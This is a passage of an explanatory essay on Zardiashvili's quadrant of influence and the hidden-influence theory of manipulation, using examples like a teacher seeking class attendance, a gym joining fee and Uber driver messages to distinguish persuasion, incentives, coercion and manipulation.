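# The Quadrant of Influence: Persuasion, Incentives, Coercion and Manipulation

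## Influence, options and the problem of defining manipulation

The quadrant of influence classifies the ways one person can get another to do something. Suppose Ruth owns a flat and wants her tenant, Daniel, to move out by June. She could argue that a flat near his new job across the city would save him two hours a day. She could offer to pay him three months' rent in cash when he hands back the keys. She could threaten to throw his furniture into the street. Or she could trick him with a forged letter from the council that condemns the building. Any of the four might get Daniel out by June, but most people would object to the threat and the forgery and see nothing wrong with the argument or the cash. The four must therefore differ in something other than their result.

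The legal scholar Aleksandre Zardiashvili, who also publishes as Lex Zard, proposed the quadrant in 2024 while working on online advertising. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) aims to give policymakers an account of manipulation that they can apply to advertisements tailored to people's recorded behaviour. Zardiashvili's Leiden doctoral thesis, *Power and dignity* (2024), contains the fuller version. Both build on earlier work by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum.

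### Agent, target, options and perception

Ruth is the agent, the one who influences, and Daniel is the target. Daniel's options are the courses of action open to him and their real consequences. He can stay and keep his long commute, or he can leave and pay for a move. Ruth's cash changes these options because leaving in June now brings him money. Her threat changes them too, if she means it.

Daniel's perception is how he understands and weighs his options. The argument about the commute changes only his perception, since the two hours were there to save before Ruth mentioned them. The forged letter also changes only his perception, since it alters his beliefs about the building but not how sound the building is. The distinction between options and perception therefore doesn't separate the argument from the forgery, although people judge them very differently. A classification needs a further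 distinction to do that, and Zard's is whether the target still has a choice.

The word "persuasion" has two senses. In the broad sense, as Zardiashvili notes, it covers all influence, from rhetoric to violent coercion. A gangster who says he persuaded a shopkeeper to pay is using this sense. In the narrow sense, to persuade people is to give them reasons that they can examine for themselves. Ruth persuades Daniel in this sense when she brings up his commute, but not when she forges a letter. A writer who switches between the two senses can make a bad argument look good. For example, "advertising is only persuasion" defends advertising only in the narrow sense, since violent coercion also counts as persuasion in the broad one.

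Zardiashvili adopts the narrow sense but still includes incentives as well as arguments, reasoning that a target can weigh an open offer of money just as they can weigh a claim about their commute.

### Why manipulation is the hard case

Persuasion and coercion both have fairly clear central cases, such as a colleague laying out the figures and a robber holding a gun. Manipulation is less clear-cut, and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, calls distinguishing it from persuasion, coercion and physical force both important and difficult.

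The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) illustrates the difficulty of defining manipulation with an example. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. He has tried giving her reasons and failed, and he is unwilling to use coercion or force. The entry lists ten tactics he might try next. For example, he could charm her into wanting to please him, or exaggerate the advantages of his plan. He could make her feel guilty for preferring her own plan, nag her, or convince her that her friends will scorn her for it. He could undermine her trust in her own judgment until she relies on his, a form of gaslighting. He could also let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she refuses.

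People call all of these "manipulation", but they have no obvious feature in common. Exaggeration misleads Tonya, but Irving can nag her without saying anything false. Gaslighting would probably fail if she saw what he was doing, whereas sulking works only if she notices it. The threat to end the friendship seems similar to coercion, though milder, while charm does not resemble coercion at all. Whether a tactic counts as manipulation also depends on the circumstances. If Tonya is planning something seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating her at all when he makes her feel guilty about it.

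The philosopher Shlomo Cohen gives a longer list in *An Elusive Concept* (2025). It includes leading questions, code words, flattery and ignoring someone. It also includes incentives and changes in the available options, which Zard's scheme puts under other headings. Cohen describes an ordinary morning on which a parent encounters one manipulation after another. The parent has set the alarm clock ten minutes fast to create a false sense of urgency. The toothpaste contains a whitener whose only purpose is to suggest cleanliness. When a small daughter will not take off her pyjamas, the parent tells her that dressing faster than a grown-up will prove she is one. On the stairs, the parent gives a grouchy landlord a big smile.

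Some of these are doubtful examples of manipulation. The owner of the alarm clock knows that it is fast, and a smile on the stairs is close to good manners. These doubts are part of the problem of defining manipulation, because people recognise it easily but disagree about where it stops. Cohen quotes Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the first philosophical papers on the subject in 1978, as saying that everyone he met knew at once what he meant by manipulation and had examples ready.

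Philosophers have often described manipulation as influence that is, in a slogan Cohen cites, "neither coercion nor rational persuasion". This fits all ten of Irving's tactics, but it also fits a great deal else. Someone who smiles at a clerk before asking for help makes no threat and offers no reason. Someone who wears a suit to a job interview hopes to make a good impression, although one day's clothes are poor evidence of what a person is like the rest of the year. Few people would call either of them a manipulator. A gruesome picture of a smoker's lung is not obviously manipulative either, even if it tells the smoker nothing new. A definition therefore has to specify which of these other kinds of influence are manipulation. The main proposals define manipulation as influence that is hidden, influence that tricks or pressures the target, or influence whose agent does not care whether it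 gives the target good reasons. Some philosophers doubt that any single definition will work.

Influence that works through cognitive biases can also be hard to classify. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgment that arises when people rely on quick mental shortcuts instead of careful thought. Zardiashvili gives the example of financial firms that advertise their past returns and add that past performance does not guarantee future results. The disclaimer is true, but the advertisement plays on people's readiness to assume that past success will continue.

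Choice architecture is how someone presents options to a person who has to choose, including the order of the options, their wording and what happens if the person does nothing. A nudge is a deliberate, non-coercive change to that presentation, or a similarly subtle influence, meant to lead people to better choices. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting the healthier food at eye level. A surgeon can nudge a patient towards an operation by saying that 90% of patients survive it rather than that 10% die. The two statements give the same information, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the first.

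Some defenders of nudges say the surgeon does not manipulate the patient, because the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other, just as a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He notices a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Jones could not have avoided bumping into people, but that does not excuse this bump. The reply seems right that a deliberate influence cannot be defended merely by pointing out that some influence was unavoidable. It does not settle the surgeon's case, though, since Jones means to harm his rival and the surgeon hopes to help the patient. Philosophers have not reached a consensus about which nudges manipulate.

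A dark pattern, or deceptive pattern, is a feature of a website or app that steers users into something they would otherwise avoid, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a long telephone call to cancel. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* gives the example of a design that lures someone into buying a product they do not need. A nudge may exploit the same bias as a dark pattern, but it is by definition meant to help the person nudged choose better, whereas a dark pattern typically serves the business that runs the site.

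### Identification, evaluation and moralised concepts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates two questions that disputes about cases like the surgeon's often mix up. The identification question is which influences are manipulation. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, if not, when and why it is wrong. Two people can agree that the surgeon manipulated the patient but disagree about whether that was wrong. Two people can also agree that the surgeon did nothing wrong, one because they think there was no manipulation and the other because they think the manipulation was justified.

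How we define manipulation still limits what we can say about whether it is wrong, and vice versa. Suppose a philosopher defines manipulation as all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong. It would then be wrong to wear a suit to an interview to make a good impression. Rational persuasion would be the only legitimate way to influence anyone, which few people accept. To avoid this conclusion, the philosopher has to narrow the definition or give up the claim that manipulation is always wrong.

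One way to answer both questions at once is to build the wrongness into the definition. This would make manipulation a moralised concept, which applies only where something is wrong. The philosopher Allen Wood's example is murder, if "murder" means wrongful homicide, because anyone who agrees that a killing was murder has already condemned it. A non-moralised concept describes what happened without settling whether it was wrong.

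Philosophers disagree about whether a threat must be illegitimate to be coercive. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, illustrates the dispute with two pairs of threats. An employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" seems to coerce, while one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" seems not to, although the penalty is the same. Defenders of moralised accounts explain the difference by saying only the first threat is illegitimate. Their opponents compare a robber who says "give me the money or I will shoot" with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Both seem to coerce, even though the officer's threat is legitimate.

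Moralised accounts build wrongfulness into the definition of coercion, which explains why coercion makes consent invalid and why people are less to blame for what others coerce them into doing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion points out that this makes it hard to see how coercion could ever be justified, as it seems to be in law enforcement. Non-moralised accounts avoid this problem, but their defenders often admit that the definition alone cannot tell anyone when coercion invalidates consent, and that deciding this takes a value judgment. Both sides therefore need a moral judgment, and they disagree about whether it belongs in the definition or comes after it.

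The same issue arises for manipulation, although few philosophers define it outright as wrongful influence. Ordinary speech suggests such a definition, since saying that Irving manipulated Tonya is usually a criticism of him. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, compare the word with "kindness", which both describes people and praises them. Philosophers call such concepts thick. Jongepier and Klenk also collect reasons to doubt that manipulation is a thick concept. In an example from Wood, a politician silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having security guards drag him out, and the audience might well applaud. Another reason is that "it can be manipulative" sounds like an informative answer to the question of what is wrong with social media, but it would be much less informative if "manipulative" already meant "influencing people in a bad way".

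The heckler example is not decisive, because a defender of the thick reading can say that the politician did something slightly wrong and that avoiding a scuffle outweighed it. The point about explanation is harder to answer, but it applies only to definitions that consist of little more than the verdict that manipulation is wrong. One could also take a middle position and define manipulation by some feature that people already have reason to dislike, such as deception. That would explain why the word has a bad name without making every instance of manipulation wrong.

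Zard defines both manipulation and coercion in non-moral terms. Zard complains that differing moral standpoints have "contaminated" legal and policy discussions of manipulation, making it hard to define malicious practices or decide who is responsible for them. In the thesis, a university that forces students to attend class coerces them, as does a police officer who jails someone, whether or not either has the authority to do so. A separate chapter covers the harms of manipulation. Classifying an influence as "manipulation" in the quadrant therefore describes how it works without judging whether it is wrong.

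That order makes sense for a regulator. Zardiashvili mentions a screening of online shops for manipulative practices, whose results the European Commission published in January 2023. The officials had to decide which practices were manipulative before they could count them.

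## The quadrant: two questions and four kinds of influence

Zard offers two questions that an official can use to sort practices before judging them. The first, which Zard calls "change", is whether the agent has changed the target's perception of the options or the options themselves. The second, "effect", is whether the target still has a choice afterwards. Each question has two possible answers, so together they make a square with four boxes.

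### The two axes

Ruth's forged letter changed only Daniel's perception of his options, while her cash changed the options themselves. Zardiashvili takes this distinction from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who distinguish a person's "decision-making process" from their "decision space". He presents the quadrant as a picture of their theory.

The effect axis runs from "choice" to "no choice". Targets have a choice if they keep at least one acceptable alternative to what the agent wants and can choose it. Zard's "no choice" therefore covers two situations. A man facing a robber's gun has no acceptable alternative to handing over his wallet, while a man under hypnosis may have many acceptable alternatives but be unable to choose any of them.

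The word "acceptable" matters because people under coercion can nearly always do something else. A student can skip a compulsory class, and a suspect can run from the police. Zardiashvili says these alternatives are unacceptable because they are likely to fail and their consequences are severe. The university may expel the student, and the police may shoot the suspect.

Zardiashvili admits that people with different moral views will draw this line in different places. Plato thought death more acceptable than the loss of freedom. Stoic philosophers argued that death is always an acceptable option and that nobody can ever lose their choice, in which case the coercion box would be empty. Zardiashvili sets these views aside as aspirations that are not reflected in the law. That is reasonable in a model for policymakers, but they have to supply their own standard of acceptability.

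The four combinations are as follows.

| What the agent changes | The target has a choice | The target has no choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | Persuasion with reasons: a teacher argues for coming to class | Manipulation: a teacher announces an attendance rule that does not exist |
| **Options** | Persuasion with incentives: a teacher offers cake to those who come | Coercion: a teacher demands attendance at gunpoint |

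The quadrant gives "manipulation" a narrower meaning than it has in ordinary speech. Noggle points out that people apply the word both to tactics that influence the target's state of mind and to those that change the target's situation. If a manager gives an employee the worst shifts until she resigns, many people would call that manipulative. But the manager has changed the employee's options, so on the quadrant it is an incentive or coercion.

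### A teacher who wants a full classroom

Zardiashvili explains the boxes with twelve examples, most of them about a university teacher during the Covid-19 pandemic. The teacher wants students who have not been exposed to the virus to attend in person, although they are allowed to join online.

The teacher first argues that people build better rapport in person, that conversation flows more naturally, and that the university has high health and safety standards. These arguments don't change the students' options. The students can consider each argument, reject it and join online as before, so this is persuasion with reasons.

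The teacher then promises chocolate cake after class for those who attend. This changes the options, because coming to class now brings cake. But a student who stays at home loses only the cake, which Zardiashvili describes as attractive but not irresistible. Offering it is therefore persuasion with incentives. The teacher offers the cake in addition to the arguments, so anyone using the quadrant has to classify each tactic separately.

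In the next example, the teacher announces that, under a new university policy, students who join online without medical evidence of exposure will count as absent. Zardiashvili classifies this as coercion because it removes the students' acceptable alternative, which was to join online without a penalty. Whether it does so depends on the consequences of an absence. If enough absences lead to expulsion, the classification is convincing. If absences have no further consequences, the policy is more like the cake, except that it attaches a small penalty to staying at home instead of a small benefit to coming in.

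The clearest case of coercion is a teacher who holds a student at gunpoint and demands that they come to class. The teacher wants the student to see the gun and compare an hour in class with losing their life. A student who didn't notice the gun would have no reason to obey. Coercion in the quadrant is therefore open influence, like persuasion.

Some philosophers go further and say that a coercer wants the victim to be rational. Zardiashvili only partly accepts this, because a gun works mainly through fear. A perfectly rational student might calculate that the teacher would be easy to overpower. But the frightened student is aware of the fear and knows its cause. Persuasion and coercion both work through the target's conscious deliberation, even when that deliberation is not very rational.

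### The teacher's hidden methods

In the remaining examples, the target cannot properly take the influence into account. The teacher might put subliminal messages, which the students cannot consciously perceive, in a presentation. The teacher might also hypnotise the students against their will, or use advanced technology to plant the idea of coming to class while they sleep, as in the film *Inception*. The students' options stay the same, but they have no opportunity to consider what is influencing them. Zardiashvili classifies all three methods as manipulation. Researchers dispute how much subliminal messages affect behaviour, but the example assumes that they work.

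Manipulators usually hide less than this. In another example, the teacher announces the same attendance policy as before, but the university has made no such policy. The students hear the announcement and know that the teacher wants them in class, but they don't know that the rule is invented. Zardiashvili calls this deception and treats all deception as manipulation because the person who hears a lie cannot see that it is false.

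The teacher says the same thing whether the policy is real or invented, and the students come to believe the same thing. The real policy is coercion because it changes the students' options: a student who joins online will count as absent. The invented policy is manipulation because it changes only their beliefs about their options, and a student who joined online anyway would find that it was still allowed. The students may feel equally forced in both cases.

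The students then discover the lie and confront the teacher. The teacher admits he or she had no authority to demand attendance, but says that coming to class is in the students' best interests and that there was no other way to convince them. In fact, the teacher finds it hard to concentrate in a nearly empty room. Zardiashvili counts this as manipulation too, because the teacher is hiding a motive.

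The teacher is asking the students to trust an opinion about their own interests. The teacher benefits from their attendance, and that is relevant to how far they should trust the opinion, even if this standard might seem strict now that they know the rules and what the teacher wants.

In a less obvious case, the teacher is selling a car and uses an inflated opening price to exploit anchoring, a bias that pulls people's estimates towards a number they have already seen. The teacher comes down during the negotiation, and the buyer thinks the final price is a good deal although it is still above the car's market value.

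The buyer hears every number and thinks about the price throughout, but doesn't notice how the opening price affects their judgment. Zardiashvili treats this effect as a hidden form of pressure. The example is open to dispute, because most people who buy used cars expect the seller to start high. If the buyer knows about anchoring and allows for it, the influence is no longer hidden, and the case for calling it manipulation is much weaker.

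In the next example, the teacher knows that a colleague loves sunshine and is trying to reach a writing goal. The teacher suggests coffee outside, secretly hoping that the colleague will miss the goal. The colleague wants to be in the sun but would prefer to finish writing first. This is a second-order preference, a preference about which of one's desires to act on. The teacher appeals to the colleague's desire for sun to get them to act against that preference.

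The same suggestion would have been persuasion if it had come from a friend who simply wanted company. Zardiashvili classifies the teacher's invitation as manipulation because its purpose is hidden, even if the colleague thinks they were persuaded, or feels coerced because the temptation was too strong.

Zardiashvili uses the same reasoning to disagree with Robert Noggle about the biblical story in which Satan tempts the fasting Christ with food. Noggle regards this as manipulation. Zardiashvili thinks it cannot be manipulation if Christ knows that Satan wants him to break his fast. If the temptation was irresistible, Satan was coercing him. If Christ could have resisted but chose not to, Satan would have persuaded him.

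The last example continues the story of the colleague, who regrets leaving the desk and is about to go back inside. The teacher starts sulking about their own personal life, hoping that sympathy will make the colleague stay. Zardiashvili compares this with guilt trips and emotional blackmail but does not say which box it belongs in.

The two questions suggest that the sulking is either persuasion with reasons or manipulation, because it leaves the colleague's options much as they were and changes how the colleague feels about them. If the teacher is really unhappy and just wants company, the sulking would be persuasion, because the colleague can weigh a friend's unhappiness against an afternoon's writing. But if the teacher still secretly wants the colleague to miss the writing goal, it is manipulation.

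An emotional appeal is therefore not necessarily manipulation. Zardiashvili gives the example of a scene in the film *Dead Poets Society*, which he counts as persuasion. A teacher shows his students a photograph of dead former pupils to encourage them to live extraordinary lives. He wants the photograph to move them, and he does not hide this.

### A procedure and a new case

The examples suggest a procedure that readers can apply to cases of their own:

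1. Identify the agent, the target and what the agent wants the target to do. If nobody intended to influence anyone, the quadrant does not apply.
2. Compare the target's real options before and after the agent acted, ignoring what the target believes about them.
3. If the options changed, ask whether the target still has an acceptable alternative. If so, the influence is persuasion with incentives. If not, and the agent acted openly, it is coercion.
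4. If only the target's perception changed, ask whether something essential about the influence is hidden from the target. If not, the influence is persuasion with reasons. If so, it is manipulation.

Steps 3 and 4 use different tests for whether the target has a choice because "no choice" has two meanings. In Zardiashvili's examples, coercion removes the target's acceptable alternatives, whereas manipulation interferes with the target's ability to choose between them.

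Suppose Nadia visits a gym and a salesman tells her there is a £60 joining fee, which he will waive if she signs up today. She signs. In fact, the gym has never charged anyone a joining fee.

The salesman has manipulated Nadia, although his offer looks like an incentive. He seems to be giving her £60 for deciding quickly, but her real options haven't changed. She could have joined without a fee before he spoke, and she could still do so tomorrow. He has changed only her perception. Nadia also doesn't know that the fee is fictional, and the offer depends on this because the saving is her reason for signing today.

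Now suppose the gym does charge the fee and has authorised the salesman to waive it. He says the same words, but joining today really is £60 cheaper than joining tomorrow. Nadia can still go home and think about it, or join a different gym, so this is persuasion with incentives.

Nadia cannot tell from the conversation which of these two cases she is in. To classify the offer, she would need to know what the gym charges other people. The quadrant is therefore of limited help to someone in the middle of a sales pitch. It is much more useful to an investigator who can inspect the gym's accounts.

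Manipulation also depends on the outcome. Zard calls it a "success concept", meaning that an agent has manipulated someone only if the influence worked. Suppose the fee is fictional but Nadia had already decided to sign, so the offer made no difference to her. The salesman would not have manipulated Nadia, but his sales pitch would still be a manipulative practice because it was an attempt to manipulate her. Similarly, if the students had guessed the teacher's real motive for wanting them in class, the teacher would have tried to manipulate them and failed. A policymaker who wants to prevent manipulation has good reason to care about such attempts before they succeed.

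Zardiashvili's classification of cookie banners, which ask website visitors to accept data processing, shows where the procedure needs more judgment. Some designs are easy to classify. A "cookie wall" blocks the page until the visitor accepts, and Zardiashvili calls it highly coercive. A site that processes visitors' data without notifying them is manipulative, as is a banner that wrongly describes some data as essential.

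Other banners let visitors accept everything with one button but make them open another screen to refuse. Zardiashvili classifies this as coercive, arguing that it makes refusing harder than accepting and in a way threatens to take up the visitor's time. This is difficult to reconcile with the definition of coercion. A few extra clicks are annoying, but most people would find them acceptable. If so, the design adds a small inconvenience to one option, which would make it an incentive. The quadrant does not specify how much inconvenience makes an alternative unacceptable.

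### Two definitions of manipulation

The law review article and the thesis use the same quadrant but define manipulation differently. In the article, Zard defines it as a successful and intentional attempt to influence someone's behaviour, where the agent "intended or disregarded" that an aspect of the influence remained hidden from the target's conscious awareness. Zardiashvili's thesis also requires success and an intention to influence, but the hidden aspect must be *essential*. The agent must also be aware that the method is likely to exploit the target's decision-making vulnerabilities, which include biases, emotions, desires and gaps in knowledge.

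The word "essential" is an improvement, because nobody who influences another person tells them everything about it. A waiter who recommends the fish may not mention that he learned about it from the chef five minutes ago. Read literally, the article's definition could make him a manipulator if his customer orders the fish. It would be different if he hid that the restaurant pays him a bonus for every fish he sells. In the thesis, what is essential depends on the context. For online advertising, Zardiashvili suggests that it can include who the advertiser is and the criteria used to target the advertisement.

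Most hidden influence will satisfy the clause about vulnerabilities. Zardiashvili counts the lack of perfect information as a vulnerability, and says it is the one deception exploits. Whenever an agent hides something essential, the target lacks information about it, and so is vulnerable in this broad sense. The more important addition is that the agent must be *aware* that the influence is likely to exploit a vulnerability.

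Negging means making people feel bad about themselves in order to influence them. Both works use it to show that people can manipulate without scheming, since they sometimes neg relatives or partners without quite meaning to. Suppose a father who wants his daughter to stay at home with him criticises her clothes whenever she plans to go out. His remarks make her stay, but he has never thought about why they work. Under the article's definition he manipulates her, because he disregards the fact that part of the influence is hidden, but under the thesis's definition he seems not to, because he isn't aware that he is exploiting her insecurity.

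Zardiashvili may not accept this result. Zardiashvili also writes that hiddenness can result from negligence, and at one point refers to the agent's "expected awareness". If this phrase means what the father should have realised, he is still a manipulator and the two definitions nearly agree. If the definition requires actual awareness, it excludes some of the negging it was meant to cover.

In the thesis's concluding chapter, Zardiashvili favours the broader reading, saying that companies exert a manipulative influence if they disregard that their practices are likely to exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. Zardiashvili also describes the definition as a synthesis of the theory that manipulation is hidden influence and Michael Klenk's theory that it is careless influence. The choice of reading would matter in an investigation, because it is usually harder to prove that a company knew about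 a likely effect than that it paid no attention to one.

### Why manipulation counts as "no choice"

Nadia could have walked out of the gym, so it may seem odd to say that she had no choice. The students who believed in the false policy could have joined online, and nothing would have happened to them. In what sense did they lose their choice?

Zardiashvili's answer is that choosing involves evaluating options as well as having them, and people can take an influence into account only if they know about it. When Nadia hears about the waived fee, she can ask herself whether £60 is worth a quick decision, but not whether she should trust a salesman who invents fees, because she doesn't know that he does. By hiding this influence on her decision, the salesman has reduced her ability to exercise choice.

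The best support for this argument comes from what happens when the target discovers the lie. Zardiashvili says that once the students learn that the university lets them choose between attending in person and joining online, they face a different set of acceptable options. The university's rules haven't changed, but the students can now use an option that was useless to them while they believed the teacher. This suggests that the lie had deprived them of something real, even though it didn't change the options the university offered.

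The argument doesn't require proof that the students would otherwise have stayed at home. Zardiashvili says nobody needs to be certain that the target would have decided differently, and treats this uncertainty as part of being manipulated. People who feel manipulated often cannot fully explain why they acted as they did, or be sure whether they did it for their own benefit or someone else's.

The argument also doesn't require the manipulator to control the target completely. Zardiashvili accepts that manipulation rarely if ever bypasses conscious deliberation altogether, and that people keep some agency even under hypnosis. This makes the account more realistic, but it also means the argument supports "less choice" more directly than "no choice".

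### Why coercion and manipulation need separate boxes

A single scale from gentle to forceful would be a simpler way to arrange the four kinds of influence, with reasons at one end, coercion at the other, and manipulation somewhere between them. This fits some cases quite well. For example, a friend who threatens to sulk is applying milder pressure than a robber who threatens to shoot.

But it does not fit the teacher's methods. Subliminal messages put no pressure on the students that they can feel, while a strict attendance policy puts a lot of pressure on them. Yet the policy is, if anything, closer to rational argument, because the students can at least read it and decide what to do about it. And making the subliminal messages more powerful would not turn them into a threat.

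In the quadrant, coercion and manipulation both leave the target without a choice, but the coercer changes the options while the manipulator changes how the target perceives them. A coercer also needs the target to notice the influence, whereas a manipulator needs the target to miss some important part of it. Zardiashvili adds that people under coercion know they lack an acceptable alternative, while people under manipulation have an "illusion of choice". This is true of Nadia and the car buyer, though not of the students who believe that a false policy leaves them no alternative.

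Separating the two doesn't assume that either is worse, since neither category is a moral judgment. Zardiashvili even suggests that manipulating a friend into having a drink can be a form of entertainment.

The distinction is also useful in practice because coercion and manipulation call for different remedies. If someone tells the students that the attendance policy is false, they are free to join online again. Telling a student more about the teacher's gun does not help, because the student already knows about it and needs a safe way to refuse. Similarly, Zardiashvili says a company can make some of its practices less manipulative by adequately disclosing intentions it would otherwise hide. Disclosure would help a visitor at a cookie wall much less, because the visitor can already see what the site's owner wants but needs a way to read the page without agreeing to it.

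## Manipulation as hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, an article about companies that collect people's data, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that manipulation is hidden influence. Zardiashvili took from them the idea that manipulators hide something. They illustrate it with an example from an ordinary workplace.

### The car dealership

The manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work longer hours in the summer. The team already want to earn money, so she argues that shoppers stay out later when the days are long and that anyone who works late has a better chance of earning extra commission. If this fails, she can offer overtime pay. The argument is meant to change how the team understand their options, while the overtime pay changes the options themselves, but Susser and colleagues count both as persuasion. In both cases,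 the manager is open about what she wants, and anyone on the team can decide that the money isn't worth a lost evening.

If the overtime pay doesn't work either, she can threaten to fire anyone who goes home on time, or hold a gun to their heads. Such a threat is coercion if it leaves them only one acceptable option. That can depend on the person, since someone with another job lined up may be able to accept being fired when a colleague cannot.

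Persuasion leaves people a choice and coercion takes it away, but Susser and colleagues think the target still makes the decision in both cases. Someone who stays late at gunpoint understands the situation, sees that staying is the only acceptable option, and stays for that reason. Afterwards, they can easily explain what happened. People also sometimes defy threats. Some Germans refused to give up their Jewish neighbours to the Nazis even under threat of death, so the decision was still theirs.

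Now suppose the manager threatens to fire people but has no authority to do it, or the gun is a convincing fake. The team may still stay late, but they no longer understand their options, because the manager has made up the fact they are basing their decision on. Susser and colleagues say that a manipulator replaces the target as the decider, though they admit that manipulators more often interfere in a decision than take it over completely. They add that people feel used when they learn they have been coerced, but played when they learn they have been manipulated.

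### Awareness instead of rationality

Susser and colleagues use two cases about martinis to reject the idea that this difference arises because manipulators make people less rational. Noggle's theory, for example, is that manipulators push people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals.

Suppose Clara loves martinis but ought not to drink. Her friends don't want to feel like drunkards themselves, so they parade the finest martinis in front of her until she has one. They have made her want something she would be better off not wanting, but they have done it openly, and she can take their behaviour into account when she decides whether to drink. On the hidden-influence account, her friends have therefore not manipulated her.

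Now suppose Clara has different friends, who know that she plans to spend the evening drinking, agrees she shouldn't, and worries about gaining weight. They share articles on social media about the calories in alcohol, knowing she will probably see them. Clara reads the articles and decides not to drink, unaware that her friends planned this. By her own standards she has made a better decision, but the authors say these friends did manipulate her. If she found out why they had posted the articles, she would realise she had acted on someone else's reasons.

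On this view, people can give in to a bad influence without anyone manipulating them, and a manipulator can lead someone to a sensible decision. The companion article *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an example of a lie that produces a rational response. Someone who wants their partner to clean the house falsely says that a mother is coming to visit. Cleaning before a visit is reasonable, so the partner reasons well, but from a false belief.

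Susser and colleagues make awareness the test because they care about whether people author their own decisions. They don't think autonomy requires freedom from all influence, which nobody has. People are at least part-authors of what they do because they can consider the influences on them and still treat their own reasons as the ones that count. If Clara knows her friends want her to stay sober, she can agree with them, resent their interference, or laugh and order a martini anyway. She can't respond in any of these ways to a plan she doesn't know about.

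The case of the shared articles is less convincing than the paper suggests. If the articles were accurate, Clara could examine every claim in them, so in one way her friends gave her good reasons. They hid only that they had posted the articles for her benefit. By the same standard, a mother who leaves a university prospectus on the kitchen table, hoping that her son will pick it up, manipulates him if he does. Some people will accept this, but others will think that the act is too innocent to count as manipulation.

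### The definition and three marks of manipulative practices

Two political theorists had already connected manipulation with hidden influence. In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Robert Goodin wrote that manipulators influence people deceptively and cause them to act against their "putative will", roughly what they would otherwise have wanted. Alan Ware wrote in 1981 that the targets of manipulation either don't know about or don't understand the ways someone is affecting their choices.

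Susser and colleagues are closer to Ware. They drop Goodin's requirement about the will, since Clara's friends led her to do what she already thought she should. They also prefer "hidden" to "deceptive", because manipulators can use the truth. For example, a person can wear their partner down in an argument by subtly bringing up something from last week that the partner still feels guilty about, without saying anything false.

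*The Quadrant of Influence* defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". The manipulator must intend the influence to be hidden. An influence is hidden if the target is not consciously aware of it, or if it thwarts their ability to notice it by undermining usually reliable assumptions. The companion article's test is stricter, because the target must be both unaware of the influence and unable to discover it easily by thinking about what is affecting their decision.

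The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose a supermarket plays slow music to make shoppers linger and hopes that they won't notice. One shopper isn't paying attention to the music but would quickly see its purpose if she did. The supermarket manipulates her under the longer article's definition but not under the companion's. The companion's stricter test seems better here because it depends less on how much attention a shopper is paying.

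Like Zardiashvili, Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as a success concept, which makes it hard to prove. An investigator would have to know what the agent intended and how the target came to decide. They therefore concentrate on manipulative practices, defined as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. These practices have three marks: the influence is hidden, it exploits a decision-making vulnerability, and it is targeted at particular people. Only hiddenness is strictly necessary. Hidden influence works by exploiting a vulnerability, and close targeting makes the practice more effective and therefore more worrying.

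Susser and colleagues apply these marks to methods Uber has used to keep its drivers working. Some of its maps mixed current demand for rides with predicted demand, which misled drivers about where they could earn higher fares. Susser and colleagues judge this clearly manipulative. Uber also sent messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" to drivers who tried to log off. These messages exploit people's preoccupation with reaching goals, even arbitrary ones, but Susser and colleagues don't consider them manipulative because they are neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly timed the messages to reach drivers whose bills were due.

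Many people would call the $330 message manipulative as it stands. Under the hidden-influence theory it isn't, because manipulation has to be hidden. A company can therefore deliberately exploit a known weakness and still not count as manipulating anyone under this theory.

### Where the quadrant departs from the theory

Zardiashvili presents the quadrant as a picture of this theory, but the two group the kinds of influence differently. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation neither convinces people, which would leave all their options open, nor compels them, which would leave only one. They say that coercion deprives people of choice, but they never put manipulation in a "no choice" column. Their main division is between open and hidden influence.

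| Kind of influence | Does the target keep acceptable alternatives? | Is the influence open? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes |
| Coercion | No | Yes |
| Manipulation | Usually | No |

Coercion therefore belongs with persuasion in their theory, whereas in the quadrant it shares a column with manipulation. They also come to doubt the quadrant's other axis, since manipulators often change people's situation to interfere with how those people decide.

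Neither axis of the quadrant tracks whether influence is hidden, yet hiddenness separates manipulation from persuasion with reasons. Zardiashvili puts manipulation under "no choice" because people cannot weigh an influence they don't know about. But if people can also lose their ability to choose when nothing is hidden, the axes will classify as manipulation some cases that Zardiashvili's definition excludes.

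### Can manipulation be open?

Several philosophers have described cases in which manipulation seems open. One is Noggle's example of Satan tempting Christ during his fast. In Anne Barnhill's example, Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend together he keeps telling her that she will make her parents "sick with fear", knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty. She cancels the trip. Barnhill says that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when it is perfectly obvious.

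Moti Gorin describes two colleagues competing for a promotion, one of whom is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival wants her to relapse so that she will lose the promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and talks vividly about the pleasures of drunkenness, and he does not hide his intentions. After a stressful event she takes a drink. She then keeps drinking and misses days at work, and he gets the promotion.

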